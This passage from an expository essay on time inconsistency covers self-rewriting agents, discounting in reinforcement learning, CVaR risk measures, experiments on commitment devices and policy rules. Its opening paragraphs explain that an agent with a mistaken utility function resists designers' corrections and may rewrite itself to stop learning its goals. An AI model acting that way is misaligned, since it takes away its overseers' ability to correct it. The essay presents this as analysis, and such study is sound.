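The theorem doesn't conflict with the causal agent's wish to become a one-boxer, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's rewriting of itself never affects what it observes, though its other acts can. A predictor who reads the agent's code breaks that assumption. Everitt and colleagues also assume exponential discounting. A present-biased agent, which doesn't discount exponentially, would rewrite its later discounting for the same reason that the cake-eater would lock away three units.

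Designers do not always want an agent to keep its goals. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they meant it to learn its goals over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because a later self with different goals would do worse by the agent's present goals.

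## Algorithms: reinforcement learning and dynamic risk measures

The proof that a self-rewriting agent keeps a good policy assumes exponential discounting, as does most reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy (the rule that gives its action in each state) to get as much reward as it can over time.

The mathematician Richard Bellman supplied the principle that makes this manageable: whatever remains of an optimal plan at a later state is optimal from that state. A program therefore doesn't have to compare whole plans. It can store one number for each state, the value of acting well from there on, and calculate it from the values of the states that might follow:

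value of a state = the highest, over all actions, of (reward now + γ × average value of the next state)

Here γ is the one-step discount factor. This is backward induction in compact form, and it requires that the score of a whole plan depend only on the current reward and the score that the agent's self in the next state would give to the rest of the plan. Exponential discounting meets this condition, but many other objectives do not.

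### Weights that change with age

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, generalised Strotz's theorem by letting the weights change as the agent ages. Write *d*ₜᵏ for the weight that the agent, at step *k*, gives to a reward at step *t*. They proved that the agent keeps its plans in every environment exactly when, for each *k*, there is a constant αₖ such that

*d*ₜᵏ = αₖ · *d*ₜ¹ for every *t* from *k* onward

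To be dynamically consistent, an agent must at every age give the remaining dates the same weights it gave them at the start, up to a common multiple. Strotz's theorem covers the special case in which weights depend only on delay. An agent that weighs all the steps it considers equally is consistent if it will run for 1,000 steps in total, but not if it always looks exactly 1,000 steps ahead.

An agent with a short horizon can put off a reward forever. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can stop once and collect a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If it counts only the current step and the next, waiting one more step always looks better, so it never stops and gets nothing. Sophisticated planning avoids this but gives two equilibria. In one, the selves at odd steps would stop, so the agent gets 1/2 at the first step. In the other,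 the selves at even steps would stop, so it gets 2/3 at the second.

Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead have the same flaw. Lattimore and Hutter think it rarely causes serious trouble, because few games have rewards like these. They also proved that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little, judged by its original standards, so rounding errors do little harm.

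### A hyperbolic learner

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, found a way to keep Bellman's method while discounting hyperbolically. A hyperbolic curve is an average of exponential ones:

1/(1 + *kt*) = ∫₀¹ γ^(*kt*) dγ

Their program uses a single neural network to learn the value of each action under many exponential discount factors at once. Each of these values satisfies a Bellman equation. The program approximates each action's hyperbolic value with a weighted sum of these values, then chooses the action with the highest sum.

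The case for such a program comes from the biologist Peter Sozou, who in 1998 treated discounting as an allowance for the risk of not surviving to collect a reward. If the risk is constant and known, discounting is exponential. If it is constant but unknown, and small risks are more likely than large ones in a particular way, discounting is hyperbolic. Fedus and colleagues tested this with a choice between paths, in which longer paths paid more and each run had its own hidden risk of death. The hyperbolic program estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for every single exponential rate they tried.

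The program also beat a strong standard program on 14 of 19 Atari video games. But a version that learned over many horizons and still chose actions using a single exponential discount rate did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from the extra learning rather than from hyperbolic discounting.

Fedus and colleagues mention preference reversals, but their program has no way of handling them. It recalculates its hyperbolic values at each step, and it neither predicts its later switches nor binds itself to an earlier choice. The path experiment could not reveal this problem because the program made only one decision per run.

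On Sozou's account, such a reversal is a mistake, because survival is evidence that the risk is low. In the earlier choice between 100 on Friday and 180 on Saturday, the chance on Monday of surviving until Friday is 1/5 and until Saturday 1/6. Someone alive on Friday should therefore put the chance of surviving one more day at (1/6)/(1/5) = 5/6. Saturday's reward is then worth 150, so waiting is still better. Weights updated this way satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The reversal appears only if the person restarts the curve on Friday and treats Saturday's chance as 1/2.

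### Conditional value at risk

Designers may also care more about a program's bad outcomes than about its average outcome. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst outcomes up to a chosen share, such as the worst 5%. When the share is 100%, CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and as the share shrinks, CVaR approaches the worst outcome.

Suppose an agent tosses a coin that pays 5 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a second toss that pays 3.5 or 10. The agent ranks its choices by CVaR at 50%, the mean of the worse half of the outcomes.

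| Plan after tails | Outcomes before the first toss | Worse half | CVaR in advance | CVaR at the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 4 | 5 or 4, equally likely | All the 4s | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble | 5 half the time, 3.5 and 10 a quarter each | The 3.5s and half of the 5s | 4.25 | 3.5 |

The agent plans to gamble but takes the 4 after tails. In advance, the worse half of the outcomes includes some 5s, which raise its average. After tails, the 5s are gone, and the worse half of the gamble is just the 3.5. CVaR at 50% is a version of Rhoda's rule, with *r*(*p*) = 2*p* − 1 for probabilities above one half and 0 below, so it also violates independence.

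### Scores that agree over time

A dynamic risk measure scores a risky position at every date. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, call it time consistent if

*R*ₜ(*X*) = *R*ₜ(*R*ₜ₊₁(*X*))

This condition requires that scoring a position directly today give the same result as applying the measure today to the score it will receive tomorrow. CVaR does not satisfy it. Tomorrow the gamble plan will score 5 after heads or 3.5 after tails. The CVaR of those two scores is 3.5, but the plan's direct score today is 4.25.

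Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved that very few measures pass. Suppose that a measure's initial score depends only on the odds of the final outcomes, that adding a sure amount raises the score by that amount, and that any possible loss counts against a position. If it is also time consistent, it must be an "entropic" measure, which for gains has the form

−(1/λ) · ln E[*e*^(−λ*X*)]

where E is the average over outcomes and λ sets the aversion to risk. As λ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary mean. With λ = 1, the gamble beats the sure 4 by 4.52 to 4.38 in advance and by 4.19 to 4 at the choice. Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem concerned an endless series of dates, and Beiglböck and colleagues showed that two periods are enough to force the same result.

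Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, reached the same family by studying which objectives a program can optimise. They proved that, for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the mean and the exponential measures are the only continuous objectives that a Bellman-style calculation can always optimise exactly. This holds even if the program stores the entire distribution of future rewards at each state, as some newer ones do. With discounting, the exponential measures work only if the program changes the function it optimises at each step.

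Their proof requires independence and also requires that adding the same amount to two gambles never reverse their ranking, because the calculation ignores what the agent has already earned. Someone with logarithmic utility for final wealth meets only the first requirement. They will keep every plan, but their choices depend on their current wealth, so the program has to track it. The family is therefore narrow both because plans must be consistent and because the program keeps no record of past earnings.

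### Three ways to build the agent

A designer who wants to use CVaR anyway can fix the policy at the start by enlarging the state. This method, which Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011, uses the fact that CVaR at a share α is the highest value, over all thresholds *b*, of

*b* − (1/α) × the average shortfall below *b*

For a fixed *b*, the agent only has to minimise an average, so Bellman's method works if the state includes the reward earned so far. In the coin example the best threshold is 5. At the choice, the sure 4 falls short by 1, while the gamble falls short by 1.5 half the time, or 0.75 on average. The agent therefore gambles as planned. It is a resolute planner because it remembers the threshold and keeps using it.

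The extra number can take any value, which greatly increases the computation needed, and the agent must also search for the best threshold. But dropping the memory can lower performance. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a problem in which a policy that remembers the past achieves a CVaR of 0.75 and every policy that ignores it gets 0.5. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to programs that learn their rewards from unreliable human judgements, and *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) proposes a different version of the calculation.

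One popular shortcut tracks a changing risk level instead of the reward so far. At the choice, the agent looks at the share of outcomes there that falls in the worse half overall. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) found that this can overestimate the resulting policy's CVaR. In the coin example, the shortcut gives about 4.46, although no plan scores more than 4.25. The shortcut assumes the least favourable share but lets the agent pick its action after seeing that share, whereas a real plan must fix the action first.

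In a second design, the algorithm looks for an equilibrium among the agent's later selves, as Strotz's consistent planner does. The agent then follows its plan, but it gives up the plan that looked best at the outset, and the equilibrium can be hard to find. In continuous time, a choice made at a single instant has no effect, so Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, let each self commit its successors for a brief interval and then shrink the interval to zero.

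Learning such an equilibrium by trial and error is harder still. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress in continuous time as very limited. Several recent papers add a small bonus for randomising, which makes a self's behaviour change smoothly instead of jumping between actions. With this bonus, *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) shows that repeatedly evaluating and improving a policy can lead to an equilibrium. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) uses the same bonus for problems with no final date and infinitely many states.

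The remaining design nests the risk measure, applying CVaR at each step to the next step's CVaR. Nested CVaR is time consistent by construction. Kupper and Schachermayer's result does not apply to it because its value depends on when information arrives as well as on the probabilities of the final outcomes. Beiglböck and colleagues proved that the time-consistent measures of this broader kind are exactly those built by nesting one-step measures.

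Nesting compounds pessimism, however. Suppose an agent loses 5 only if ten coin tosses in a row land tails, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Ordinary CVaR at 50% is about −0.01. Nested CVaR is −5, because it counts only the worse half of each toss, which is always tails. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a similar case at 10%, in which the nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

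The designs behave differently if the agent in the coin example can also take a sure 4.1 before the first toss:

| Design | What the agent does | CVaR of the result, judged at the start | Most it would pay to avoid the ten tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate CVaR at each step | Waits, meaning to gamble, then takes the 4 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Enlarge the state | Waits and gambles | 4.25 | 0.01 |
| Seek an equilibrium | Takes the 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.01 |
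| Nest the measure | Takes the 4.1 | 4.1 | 5 |

If the user cares about the final total, enlarging the state is the best of these methods when the computation is feasible. The usual objection to resolute choice, that nobody can act against what they now prefer, is weak here because, when the program chooses, it has no preference apart from the policy it computed.

### Inferring what inconsistent people want

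Programs also have to learn what people want by watching them, and a program that assumes people choose consistently can infer the wrong preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) imagine Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop.

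Their model explains Alice as naive and Beth as sophisticated, with both discounting hyperbolically. When Alice predicts a later choice, she discounts from the present, while Beth discounts from the time of that choice. The program then uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's tastes, beliefs, discount rate and type of planner from the observed route. If Alice is naive, for instance, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to have walked past the doughnut shop.

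In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two walks and went to the café on a third. Under a model that didn't allow for inconsistency, these choices implied a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak support for the café, and the judges' agreement doesn't show that the inference was right, because the person was invented. When judges saw only one walk and had no other information about the walker, they more often suggested false beliefs or a simple preference for one shop, and the model's inferences showed the same pattern.

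Risk attitudes can mislead an observer in a similar way. Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage gambling task, and it described about 40% of them better than a model based on averages. The averages model had made the clearly risk-averse participants look like slower learners who tended to repeat their choices, but they were partly avoiding options they knew less about.

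In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that more data of the same kind may not help to infer an agent's preferences. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With discount weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After joining, exercise is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A resolute person joins and exercises, a naive one joins but goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins.

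Someone who would get nothing out of exercise also never joins the gym, so an observer can't tell that person from the sophisticated one. Skalse and Abate considered people who are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so, which gives an observer more information. They found that even unlimited observation generally doesn't reveal enough to work out which policy would be best for the person. Offering a device that makes people exercise could distinguish the two, because the sophisticated person would pay up to 1 for it and the other would pay nothing.

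## Laboratory and field experiments on reversals and commitment devices

Offering people a commitment device can help show whether they foresee their own lapses. Psychologists began offering such devices in experiments in the early 1970s, first to pigeons.

### Reversals in pigeons and people

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green (1972) let pigeons choose between two seconds of access to grain straight away and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The birds always took the smaller reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice. Pecking one key led, after a delay, to the same two options, and pecking the other led, after the same delay, to the larger reward alone. When the delay was short, the birds kept both options open and then took the smaller reward. When the delay was long, they chose the key that led only to the larger reward.

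A hyperbolic curve implies this pattern. When the smaller reward is *T* seconds away, it is worth 2/(1 + *T*) and the larger is worth 4/(5 + *T*), so the larger is worth more only when *T* exceeds three seconds. A bird that discounted exponentially would gain nothing by giving up an option.

Ainslie ran a similar experiment in 1974. Ten pigeons could peck a key for a small immediate reward or hold back and get a larger one later, and most pecked on more than 95% of trials. Three learned to peck a different key beforehand, which kept the tempting key from becoming available. They ignored this other key when it had no such effect. These birds did not need foresight, since they could learn from repeated trials which pecks brought more food. People can also learn from experience that a commitment device helps them, so buying one does not prove that they correctly predicted their own behavior.

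In 1995, Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein found that 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both became shorter. But comparing long delays with short ones tests only stationarity. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen followed a single choice over time by asking office workers in Amsterdam to pick a snack for the following week, then letting them choose again when the snack arrived. More of them picked an unhealthy snack the second time.

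Even workers who order fruit for next week and then switch to chocolate need not be dynamically inconsistent. Suppose each worker thinks there is a 40% chance of craving chocolate next week and otherwise prefers fruit. All of them order fruit, and 40% then switch to chocolate, although none has any present bias. Philipp Strack and Dmitry Taubinsky analysed this problem in 2021. Such a worker would never pay to rule out the switch, so a reversal is stronger evidence of inconsistency when the person also wants to prevent it.

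### Why experimenters use work instead of money

Most early human experiments offered sums of money at different dates. But a person who can borrow at 1% a month should prefer $110 next month to $100 today, however impatient they are, because they can borrow $100, spend it now, and repay $101 when the $110 arrives. So their choice reflects the interest rate they face and is weak evidence of when they prefer to consume. Someone who doubts that the experimenter will pay next month also has a reason to take the $100 today. Yet many participants do not choose the option that would make them richest, and economists disagree about what their answers measure.

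Experiments that use work instead of money avoid much of this problem, since people can't borrow free time as they can money. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had about 100 students divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two later dates. When the first date arrived, the students divided the tasks again and assigned about 9% fewer to that day. The estimated β was about 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money. Students with more present bias in their work choices were more likely to want a device that would hold them to the first division. Of the 80 who finished the study, 59% wanted it when it was free, but hardly anyone would pay even 25 cents for it.

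Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, also measured how well people foresee their own bias. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on a later date, with pay always arriving later. They wanted 10–12% fewer tasks on the day than for any future date, and the estimated β was 0.83. If the unpleasantness of the work grew with the square of the number of tasks, someone with that β who chose 40 tasks for a future date would choose about 33 (40 × 0.83) on the day. The actual drop was smaller because the estimate also allows for how quickly the work became unpleasant.

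Participants also predicted how many tasks they would choose when a later date came. A fully sophisticated person in the example would predict 33 and a fully naive one 40. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that people understood only 9–18% of their present bias, which implies a predicted β between 0.97 and 0.985. In the example, such a person would predict about 39. This is strong evidence of naivety, although people may treat a prediction as a target and set it higher than they expect to reach. Participants also wanted 4–12% fewer tasks when they had just finished some work. This fits projection bias, since tired people may expect to be tired later.

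Present bias may be larger in ordinary life than in many experiments. Experiments often carry out only one of a participant's choices, picked at random, so even an immediate consequence is uncertain. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and again just before starting. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain.

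### How strong present bias is

Meta-analyses of these experiments agree that present bias is weak for money but disagree about other rewards. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, covered experiments in which people split a sum or a workload between two dates. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covered a wider range of methods. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a bachelor's thesis from Charles University in Prague, includes the most estimates.

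| Meta-analysis | Evidence | β after correction for selective reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | 220 estimates from 28 articles | No present bias for money; 0.90 to 0.99 for work |
| Cheung and colleagues | 86 studies | 0.938 for money; 0.750 for other rewards |
| *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | 1,050 estimates from 130 studies | 0.95 to 0.99 for all rewards together |

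The first row's corrected figures come from the summary in Reddinger's *Temptation* (2024). The reviews disagree partly because they count different things. Cheung and colleagues include food and other goods people consume immediately, and found stronger present bias for these than for work. Their 95% interval for non-monetary rewards runs from 0.643 to 0.857. They corrected only the money estimates, because they found no selective reporting in the rest. The thesis found signs of it concentrated in field studies and experiments with work. If that is right, correcting for it would move the non-monetary estimate of 0.750 closer to 1.

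Corrections of this kind also have a mixed record. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes a comparison of 15 psychology topics that had both a meta-analysis and a large preregistered replication. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large as the replications did, and three standard corrections did little to close the gap. Another review, of research in medicine and psychology, found that publication bias was generally mild. It is therefore reasonable to think that the average person has some present bias about work and consumption, but not to rely on the second decimal place of the estimates.

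An average also hides much variation, and moderate bias does not always change a decision. With a β of 0.75, for example, the cinema viewer with a coupon would still wait for the best film.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that records of ordinary behaviour usually contain enough information in principle to recover a person's discount factors, but the estimates are imprecise because the data capture reversals poorly. Cheung (2024), in *Time preference*, concludes that there is not yet a gold standard for measuring time preference.

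### Sorting planners under risk

Rhoda and the ticket holder reverse their plans because of how they weigh risks, so experimenters need different tests for people like them. Many experiments start from a common pattern in which people prefer a sure £30 to an 80% chance of £50, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30 when both chances are divided by four. This pair of choices violates independence.

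Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles of dynamic choice whose violation could explain the common ratio effect. They found a violation of timing independence, the principle that it makes no difference whether a person commits to an option before a chance event or chooses after it. They did not sort people into types.

Hey and Lotito (2007) tried to sort individuals into the types named in their title, *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* One of their trees closely resembles McClennen's problem with the extra dollar. A person has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between a sure £30 and an 80% chance of £50, and otherwise gets nothing. The person can instead decide at the start to receive £31 if the 25% chance comes up and £1 if it doesn't.

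The 50 students in the experiment played 12 decision trees and bid in an auction for the right to play each one. The bids help distinguish sophisticated planners from the other two types. Naive and resolute planners both expect to carry out the best plan, so they should bid its full value to them. Sophisticated planners know they will stray from it, so they should bid less. The choices at the later node then separate the naive planners from the resolute ones.

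In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009), Hey and Panaccione used a simpler task with 71 participants in Rome. Each had €40 to divide between two options, left and right. After chance picked one option, the participant divided the money on it between two further options, and chance picked again. Each participant did this 27 times with different probabilities. Hey and Panaccione added a myopic type, who treats each decision as the last.

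For example, suppose left has a 60% chance at every stage. With one set of preferences that violates independence, naive and resolute planners both put €25.55 on the left at first. If left comes up, the resolute planner puts €18.33 of that on the left again, as planned, while the naive planner now prefers an even split. Myopic and sophisticated planners both start with €20 on each side and then split evenly, so the experimenters needed the other problems to tell them apart.

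| Experiment | People | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 50 | 50% | 40% | 10% | Not tested |
| Hey and Panaccione, everyone | 71 | 13% | 55% | 23% | 10% |
| Hey and Panaccione, clear cases only | 36 | 6% | 61% | 17% | 17% |

Both experiments found many resolute planners, whereas economists usually assume that people are sophisticated. But each person was classified only by which type's model best fitted their choices, and in the Rome experiment no type fitted significantly better than the rest for about half the participants. People also answer differently about 25–35% of the time when an experimenter asks the same question twice. Many participants may satisfy expected utility, in which case all the types predict the same choices. Among the 28 York students who clearly violated expected utility, 15 were classified as naive, 12 as resolute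 and one as sophisticated.

The procedure may also have encouraged resolve. Hey and Lotito gave students 15 minutes to study and practise each set of four trees, and suspected that the students used this time to work out a strategy and saw that it was worth keeping. The experimenters also could not observe the students' plans. If they had asked for a plan without enforcing it, the students would have had no reason to answer honestly, and enforcing it would have turned the task into precommitment.

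*Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) tested separability, which resolute planners violate, and its results cast doubt on the idea that such planners make up a large share of people. Each participant made one real choice between a sure £8 and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose at once. Another first had to survive a single risk, with a 25% chance of success, and a third had to survive six risks in a row with the same overall chance. Resolute planners with the usual preferences should gamble more often after surviving than those who chose at once, but the experiment found no evidence that the earlier risks affected the choice.

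Good luck might also make people cautious, and the two effects could cancel out. The experiment included a group with six risks partly to make any such caution easier to see. This design tests separability more cleanly than the repeated tasks do, because each person makes only one choice, which leaves little room for practice or for habits carried over from other problems. But it allows comparisons only between groups, while the repeated tasks offer some evidence about individuals. The share of resolute planners may depend on how long people have to think and how often they face the same kind of problem.

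In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues repeated the Rome design, but participants had to judge the probabilities from a changing pattern of coloured squares. A significant share again chose consistently, and myopic behaviour was slightly more common when no real money was at stake. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested several principles on the same people and found that violations of reduction depended heavily on the size of the probabilities.

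### Devices outside the laboratory

Five field trials have shaped much of the discussion of commitment devices. All took place among people with low or modest incomes in the Philippines or India.

- **Locked savings.** Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered bank clients an account that they could not draw on until a date or a savings target of their own choosing. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account.
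- **Smoking deposits.** Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) invited smokers to pay money into an account for six months. Those who then failed a urine test for nicotine lost it to charity.
- **Work targets.** Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) let data-entry workers set themselves a daily target. Anyone who missed it got half the usual rate for the day, and anyone who met it got only the usual pay.
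- **Sobriety pay.** Frank Schilbach (2019) let rickshaw drivers choose between a fixed daily payment and one that was higher if they passed a breath test.
- **Savings instalments.** Anett John (2020) offered savers a plan of regular deposits, with a penalty for default that they set themselves.

| Trial | Sample | Take-up | Price to the user | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings | 710 clients offered the account | 28% | No access to the money | Balances grew by about 80 percentage points more than in the control group after a year |
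| Smoking deposits | 781 smokers offered the contract | 11% | The deposit, if they failed | 3 percentage points more passed the test |
| Work targets | About 100 workers | Chosen about a third of the time | Half pay below the target | Offering the choice raised output by about 2% |
| Sobriety pay | 229 drivers | Over half gave up money for it | Up to 30 rupees a day, even if sober | Sobriety incentives raised savings by about 60% |
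| Savings instalments | 913 savers in the whole study | 27% | The penalty, if they defaulted | Bank savings rose, but 55% of buyers defaulted |

These estimates compare everyone who received the offer, including those who refused it, with people who did not receive it. If the smoking contract affected only the 11% who signed, an overall rise of 3 percentage points means a rise of about 27 points among signers. The effect persisted in surprise tests at 12 months, well after the smokers last had money at stake.

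The work targets provide the best evidence that people choose commitment because they know they need it. Workers typed more as payday approached, as present bias predicts. Those whose output rose most near payday chose targets more often and gained more from them, and this link grew stronger with experience. The measure of present bias came from the same job as the targets, and the workers had months to learn about themselves.

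Schilbach's drivers provide the clearest evidence that some people will pay for commitment. The sobriety option paid drivers 120 rupees if they arrived sober and 60 if they did not. About a third preferred it to 150 rupees paid regardless of sobriety, so they gave up at least 30 rupees a day to have a reason not to drink. Randomly assigned sobriety incentives raised savings by 60%. Higher earnings and lower spending on alcohol explained no more than half of that increase. Sobriety also reduced the effect of a locked savings account, which suggests that alcohol had been weakening the drivers' self-control over money too.

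In John's trial, many savers chose a commitment device that was too weak. They picked the lowest penalty allowed, about a day's wage, and most of them then missed enough deposits to incur it. This fits partial naivety. Savers whose answers suggested that they had present bias and knew it were less likely to buy the plan, perhaps because they saw that the penalty would not hold them to it.

More recent work points to gentler devices. Laura Derksen, Jason Kerwin and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary clinic appointment, with no penalty for missing it, more than doubled the rate of HIV testing among men in Malawi. Most men who chose a device that put their own money at stake did not get tested and lost the money. Appointments, like if-then plans, may work partly as reminders, and unlike deposits they do no harm to people who fail to follow through.

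### Who chooses commitment

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym to find out whether accepting a commitment contract reveals self-knowledge. In one kind of contract, a member gave up a sure $80 for $80 paid only if they visited at least a set number of times over four weeks. Because the contract could never pay more than the sure sum, its only attraction should have been the pressure to exercise. Many members accepted, and those offered contracts exercised more.

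The researchers also offered the opposite contract, which paid members only if they went to the gym fewer than a set number of times. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, even though few people need help to stay away from the gym. Some members must have misjudged the offers, misunderstood them, or felt that the researchers wanted them to accept.

Carrera and colleagues also measured awareness of present bias without using these contracts. They asked members how much they would pay for a bonus on each visit, and how often they expected to go with it. Suppose a member expects 8 visits a month with a $1 bonus and 10 with a $2 bonus. For someone with no self-control problem, the extra dollar per visit is worth about $9 a month, or $1 for each of an average of 9 visits. A member who would pay $12 for the extra dollar per visit must value the added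 push to exercise at about $3. Comparing forecasts with attendance then shows how much of their self-control problem members fail to foresee.

Members who showed more present bias, or more awareness of it, were hardly more likely to accept contracts. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency, demand for contracts fell. A contract with a penalty appeals to people who expect to succeed, so it becomes less attractive when they learn how often they fail.

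This conflicts with the results for work targets and for Augenblick's students, whose present bias did predict demand for commitment. The difference may be due to experience, since the data-entry workers had faced the same choice repeatedly and learned what the penalty did, while the gym members were evaluating an unfamiliar contract. In any case, take-up alone is a poor measure of how many people are sophisticated planners. The same caution applies to the locked savings accounts, because clients may have found it hard to refuse a bank representative who explained the account in person.

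### Why people rarely pay to bind themselves

Few firms sell commitment devices outside these trials, and take-up in the trials is usually between 10% and 30%. David Laibson's 2015 explanation is that present bias creates a demand for commitment, but uncertainty about the future, the price of the device and partial naivety each reduce that demand and together can eliminate it.

Suppose a task brings a later benefit of 8, and its cost on the day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Beforehand, the person wants to do it whenever the cost is below 8, but on the day they do it only if the cost is below 8β. Judged in advance, leaving the choice open is worth 6.4β − 3.2β², while a device that forces them to do the task every time is worth 8 − 5 = 3.

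| True β | Believed β | Value of staying free | Value of the device | Would the person accept it free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 3.11 | 3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4, but they expect 3.07 | 3 | No |

The device is attractive only to someone who believes their β is below 0.75, or below about 0.6 if the device costs 0.3. Most of the averages in the meta-analyses are above these values, and people underestimate their own bias. Low demand is therefore compatible with widespread present bias.

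Data on gym contracts suggest that naivety explains part of the gap. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. On average, they gave up $600 in savings over their membership.

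A sophisticated gym member might choose the flat fee because visits are easier to make when they cost nothing at the door. But this does not explain why members who paid extra for a monthly contract, which they could cancel at any time, were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had committed themselves for a year. The monthly members seem to have overestimated how readily they would cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier attribute the pattern to overconfidence about future self-control or efficiency, but their data do not fully separate the two.

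### Whether commitment made people better off

The trials record what people did after accepting a commitment device, but none measures welfare directly, so it is hard to tell how much that behaviour was worth to them. People's bank balances may rise because they spend less on temptations, but also because they go without medicine or deposit cash they already kept at home.

The smoking trial shows that a commitment device's average effect is not enough to judge whether it helps the people who use it. Offering the contract to 781 smokers raised the quit rate by 3 percentage points, or about 23 people. But about two thirds of the 83 who signed failed, so some 55 people lost their deposits and went on smoking. Anyone who puts a high value on quitting would still accept that trade-off. The savers who defaulted in John's experiment had no such gain to offset the penalty, and a device that raises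 average savings can leave most of the people who choose it worse off.

Carrera and colleagues also estimated members' preferences in a beta-delta model. They calculated that offering the gym contracts, which penalise people who fall short, lowered members' welfare overall, and that a simple subsidy for each visit would have raised attendance by the same amount more efficiently. These results depend on the model and the kind of contract, so they don't show that a locked savings account or a clinic appointment does harm.

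Anyone making such a calculation must also decide whether to judge by the member's long-run view or by what the member wants that evening. Experiments can measure how much these two rankings differ and how well people foresee the difference, but they cannot show which ranking to use.

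## The record of institutions: monetary rules, fiscal rules and constitutions

Commitment devices were useful to the gym members and data-entry workers because their preferences changed when the time came to act. A government can need such a device even if its aims never change. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that the best policy to announce today may not be the best one to carry out later, even for a well-meaning and well-informed government.

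### Promises that stop being worth keeping

In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. The government announces that it will build no levees. People know that the government always does what is best at the time, so they build their houses anyway, and the government then protects them.

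Unlike the addict's preferences, the government's stay the same. It most prefers an empty flood plain, then protected houses, then unprotected houses. But people decide whether to build on the plain by predicting whether the government will protect them with levees. By the time it decides, the houses are already there, so refusing levees can no longer keep people away. Kavka's toxin puzzle works the same way.

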